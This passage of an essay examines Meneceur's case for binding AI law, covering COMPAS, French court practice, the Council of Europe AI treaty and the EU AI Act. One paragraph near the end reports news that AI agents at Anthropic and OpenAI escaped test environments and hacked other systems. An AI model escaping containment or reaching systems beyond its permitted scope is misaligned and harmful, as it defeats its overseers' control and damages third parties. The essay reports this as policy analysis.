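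Meneceur supports some uses of data in the courts. He told Avenue Code that AI could be a "remarkable tool" for administering justice, for example in studying why caseloads and staffing differ so much between countries. He also asked why only those who can pay should have AI-enhanced search of case law. The 2025 study describes a French service that cut missed appointments by 30% by texting people reminders. The service barely counts as AI, but it fits his advice to start from a need.

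### The "approximation industry" and recent practice

The phrase "approximation industry", from the subtitle of Meneceur's 2025 article, describes COMPAS well, because a tool can be roughly right across thousands of people while a litigant is entitled to a decision on their own case. In the December 2025 study, Meneceur applies a similar criticism to language models trained on court decisions. Their training data contains only the final text, not the hearing, the exchanges between the parties or how the file developed. The models may also give too much weight to ordinary first-instance decisions, because there are so many of them, and too little to the few landmark rulings that lawyers treat as authoritative.

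Developers could fix part of this by ranking sources by the court that issued them. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, a French research report on predictive tools, also want a way to rank decisions on the merits, but note that nobody has yet developed one. Information about the hearing is harder to supply, although courts that record and transcribe more of their work will make more of it available.

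France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, has taken a position close to Meneceur's. It has used AI since 2019 to anonymise decisions and since 2020 to help send appeals to the right chamber, and it has tested software that looks for conflicting rulings. But its April 2025 report found no acceptable use of AI as an aid to decision-making, because judges might come to depend on it and case law might stop developing. This supports Meneceur's view of what AI should not do in court more than his case for legislation, since the court reached this view about its own work without a statute requiring it to. However, a vendor probably cannot restrain itself as a public institution with independent judges can.

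The court's line may be hard to maintain. The same report considers using AI to help with drafting, including analysing precedents in some types of case, and a judge who starts from a machine's draft has already seen a suggested result. According to Meneceur's study, French court staff also use commercial AI unofficially to cope with their workload. Charters and statutes will have little effect on this use because nobody reports it.

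Meneceur's claim that machines cannot reason about law has held up less well than the rest of his case. Vergès and Vial (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the reasoning of judges*, tested whether generative AI could understand a legal situation, reach a suitable decision and draft the judgment. They found some real legal skills but also many flaws in reliability and security. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those flaws are weak evidence about current systems. Meneceur would do better to base his case on authority, because somebody has to answer for a judgment and hear the party who objects, however good the draft is.

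### Beyond the courts

The arithmetic of COMPAS applies whenever someone sorts people by a predicted outcome, as lenders do when they predict defaults and some employers do when they screen job applicants. It even applies to a judge who decides on bail without software, because human decisions also produce false positives. With a scoring tool, however, one company's choice of which errors to accept affects thousands of people, and outsiders can measure the result if they get the data.

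The argument about judging applies much less widely. A program that looks for tumours on a scan does not interpret an open-textured rule, and its errors show up in later tests. The guarantee of a fair trial does not cover someone refused a job interview, although laws against discrimination may. Outside the courts, then, Meneceur's examples make a stronger case for binding rules on scoring people than on AI in general.

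## What binding law has delivered: the European treaty and the AI Act

Meneceur calls for binding law based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In 2018 he asked for outside audits, plain explanations and a way to challenge a system before a judge, and by 2025 he had added liability and sanctions. These proposals are detailed enough to compare with two laws Europe adopted in 2024, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention and the European Union's AI Act.

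People who agree that AI needs "regulation" may want different things. In *Four shades of AI regulation* (2022), Meneceur, the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid and the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha mapped these "normative and definitional conflicts" (Cairn.info's translation). Some people fear losing control of a superintelligence, and some researchers want technical methods for certifying machines. Critics of existing systems want to protect fundamental rights and rebalance power, while the European Union regulates a market by checking that products are safe.

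Meneceur's demands mostly match those of the critics who defend rights. The AI Act grew largely out of product safety law, but the Framework Convention did not, as the Lund University lawyer Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention should therefore be closer to what Meneceur demands.

### Earlier treaties as models

Meneceur's chapter in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* starts from the Council of Europe's experience regulating technology. Three of the Council's treaties are the obvious models.

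| Treaty | Subject | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | Personal data | January 1981 | October 1985 |
| Oviedo Convention | Biomedicine | April 1997 | December 1999 |
| Budapest Convention | Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 |
| Framework Convention | AI | September 2024 | Not yet |

The older treaties contain some specific rules. The Oviedo Convention prohibits profiting from the human body, and the Budapest Convention requires states to make hacking a crime. The treaties have also lasted, partly because they rarely refer to particular technologies. The Council of Europe's *Etude de faisabilité* (2020), a feasibility study for an AI treaty, notes that the Oviedo Convention does not define biomedicine and that Convention 108 defines personal data without mentioning algorithms.

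Such treaties can spread well beyond Europe. According to CAIDP, an American research group on AI policy, 56 countries had ratified Convention 108 by the end of 2020, more than the number of Council of Europe members at the time. The Council's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Kazakhstan joined the Budapest Convention in October 2026. But definite rules can keep countries away, and neither Germany nor the United Kingdom has ever signed the Oviedo Convention.

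### How the AI treaty lost its individual rights

The Council's member governments decided in May 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI. Meneceur asked "Towards a framework convention?" in slides dated the following month, so he was taking up an idea governments were already considering. In October 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, called for a binding treaty. It found companies' voluntary ethical principles insufficient and wanted "an independent and proactive oversight mechanism", according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument*.

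The feasibility study followed in December. One of its reasons for new law was that a system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if it deals with millions. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* lists the options, which included updating Convention 108 or the Budapest Convention, writing a new treaty, and adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. The protocol would probably have suited Meneceur's aims best, because individuals could have taken violations to the Strasbourg court.

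Governments chose a framework convention. Stoyanova reports that the study listed three advantages of this form: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

The first public draft, from June 2022, was much stronger than the final treaty. It covered public and private bodies and gave people the right to see relevant records, have a human review a decision and know that they were dealing with an AI system. In the July 2023 draft, the negotiators removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. Critics blamed the involvement of non-member states such as the United States, but Stoyanova warns that any one state's influence is hard to document because the negotiations were confidential. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, according to the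 Council of Europe.

### What the treaty requires

Most of the duties in the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), begin by stating that each party "shall adopt or maintain measures". These measures must protect human dignity, ensure transparency and oversight, and make someone accountable for harm. One article covers judicial independence and access to justice, which are central to Meneceur's work. States must also give people a way to complain to a competent authority. Regulators may ban some uses or impose a moratorium, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*.

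The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts", but can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". These may include voluntary measures, according to the official explanatory report, which Stoyanova quotes. A state could therefore meet part of a binding duty by promoting the kind of charter that Meneceur considers inadequate.

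The treaty would treat his own examples differently. A court that used COMPAS would be a public authority, so the treaty would cover its use of the scores. The Dutch arbitration service e-Court was a private business, so its users' protection would depend on the option their government chose. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies and Ukraine to take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act, so inside the EU the treaty may add little to what companies already have to do.

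States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still binds them. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. These are large gaps in a human rights treaty, since mass surveillance is often carried out for national security.

The treaty creates a supervisory body, the Conference of the Parties, made up of official representatives of the states that have joined. It cannot fine anyone, and no court hears individual complaints under the treaty. Governments will in effect be judging one another, which falls short of the independent oversight the Assembly asked for.

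### Binding but vague

The treaty's duty to "adopt or maintain measures" is legally binding, but a government can often say that its existing laws are enough. Meneceur's complaint about general ethics therefore also applies to the treaty, and is probably the most damaging objection to it.

Stoyanova replies that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. The Strasbourg court regularly cites other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and it could use the AI treaty's principles in the same way. This is partly convincing, because the right to "private life" is also vague and decades of judgments have made it fairly precise. But the argument depends on a court with no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, which have all signed the treaty.

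According to Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe publishes feasibility study on developing a legal instrument*, the feasibility study recommended combining a treaty of general principles with more detailed instruments, binding or non-binding, for particular sectors. This combination would meet Meneceur's objection to general rules. For the courts, however, the Council has so far produced the CEPEJ's guidelines, which are soft law.

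### Two ratifications out of five

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months later. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October. The Council of Europe listed no further ratification in November, so the treaty was not in force in early December 2026 and cannot take effect before spring 2027.

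This is not unusually slow. The Budapest Convention, which had the same threshold, took two years and seven months to enter into force. The list of signatories gives more reason for doubt. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately from the EU, so the missing ratifications by Council of Europe member states will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, which have signed but not ratified. The United States, whose participation was supposed to justify a more flexible text, has also signed but not ratified.

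The Council of Europe still works with companies by agreement. In October 2026 it signed a cooperation framework with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

### The AI Act in the courtroom

The AI Act binds companies directly. In a paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, Barichella (2025) describes the Act's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal. The Act bans practices in the top category and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems, the main requirement is that people be told they are dealing with AI.

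The high-risk list includes systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. It leaves out purely administrative tools, so these duties should not apply to the Cour de cassation's anonymisation software, but they would apply to a program that proposed a judgment. A tool like COMPAS would probably be at least high-risk. The Act also bans systems that predict whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits.

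Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. Much of this resembles Meneceur's 2018 list, though the AI Act also imposes fines.

The Act's audit requirements fall short of those on Meneceur's list. Developers of software for judges can certify their own compliance without outside approval, though a national authority can investigate afterwards. Barichella lists this reliance on self-assessment among the Act's weaknesses, along with too little attention to effects on society as a whole.

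The Act also does little to establish liability. A person can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system, but the Act creates no right to compensation. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A defendant given an unfair risk score would have to rely on other law.

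The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, for uses such as those in the courts, until December 2027 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Legislators can delay the protection a binding rule gives by postponing the date it takes effect.

### The Commission's powers over AI models

The rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

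The first serious test may come soon. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

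Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to testing before a company releases a system or model, but not to "testing in real world conditions". Lawyers could disagree about a test that a company meant to keep inside a simulation but that reached a stranger's computer. They could argue that it was still laboratory research, despite the accident, or that reaching the computer made it a real-world test.

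The text of the Framework Convention handles this slightly better, because its research exemption excludes testing with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", whatever the developer intended. But the treaty is not in force, and it would bind states rather than the two companies.

The episode supports Meneceur's thesis because it is good evidence that binding law gives an authority powers that no charter provides. It does not yet show that these powers work, because the Commission has made no finding and the known facts came from the companies themselves.

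### Who fills in the details

The AI Act requires developers to look for bias, but it does not say how far false positive rates may differ between groups, so it would not settle the conflict over COMPAS. Much of the answer may come from technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The title of Gornet's 2025 thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, describes this route.

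A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. If the committee writing a standard settles on one measure of fairness, it makes a choice that Meneceur wanted to leave to legislators and judges. Company experts often have more time and money to take part in such committees than the people the AI systems score, so his objection to private designers still partly applies.

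Several safeguards give these standards advantages over a company's private code. The Commission can refuse to recognise a standard, companies may show compliance in other ways, and the EU's Court of Justice treats recognised standards as part of EU law. Still, legislators could have decided the hardest questions themselves, at least for courts and policing, and left the committees to work out how to measure the result.

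### Too early, or too rigid

Legislators can also draft a law before they understand what it should cover. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on these models during the negotiations. If it had appeared a year or two later, they would have had to amend a finished law. Barichella still finds the Act too inflexible for a field that changes so fast.

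The treaty's broad wording will go out of date more slowly than a definite rule would, but it is vague and gives a judge less to enforce. Meneceur's proposals do not remove this trade-off, but his combination of advance rules and later liability reduces it, because courts can apply liability to harms that nobody foresaw.

The feasibility study points out that states have already regulated medicines, biomedicine and cars. Those industries have survived, which answers the claim that regulation must destroy innovation. The rules may still cost companies money, and small companies will find the paperwork harder to afford than large ones.

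Meneceur's view of the two laws is hard to determine. He complained about conflicting norms in March 2025, after both were adopted, but he was warning about the accumulated rules as a whole.

### The British case for international principles first

The United Kingdom accepts the need for international rules but is in less of a hurry to legislate at home. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*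 (Business Quarter, December 2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill.

The argument for this order is sensible, because AI companies operate across borders and *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that divergent national rules may fragment international cooperation. The argument resembles Meneceur's 2018 defence of soft law as preparation for legislation, and is just as open-ended.

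Britain could also ratify the Framework Convention, which it signed in September 2024 but has still not ratified more than two years later. At the signing, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, praised the treaty's protections for human rights. Ratification would bring the treaty closer to taking effect, whereas the contents and legal status of a new compact are still undecided. Neither option would save Parliament much work, because British courts cannot enforce a treaty directly until Parliament has written it into domestic law.
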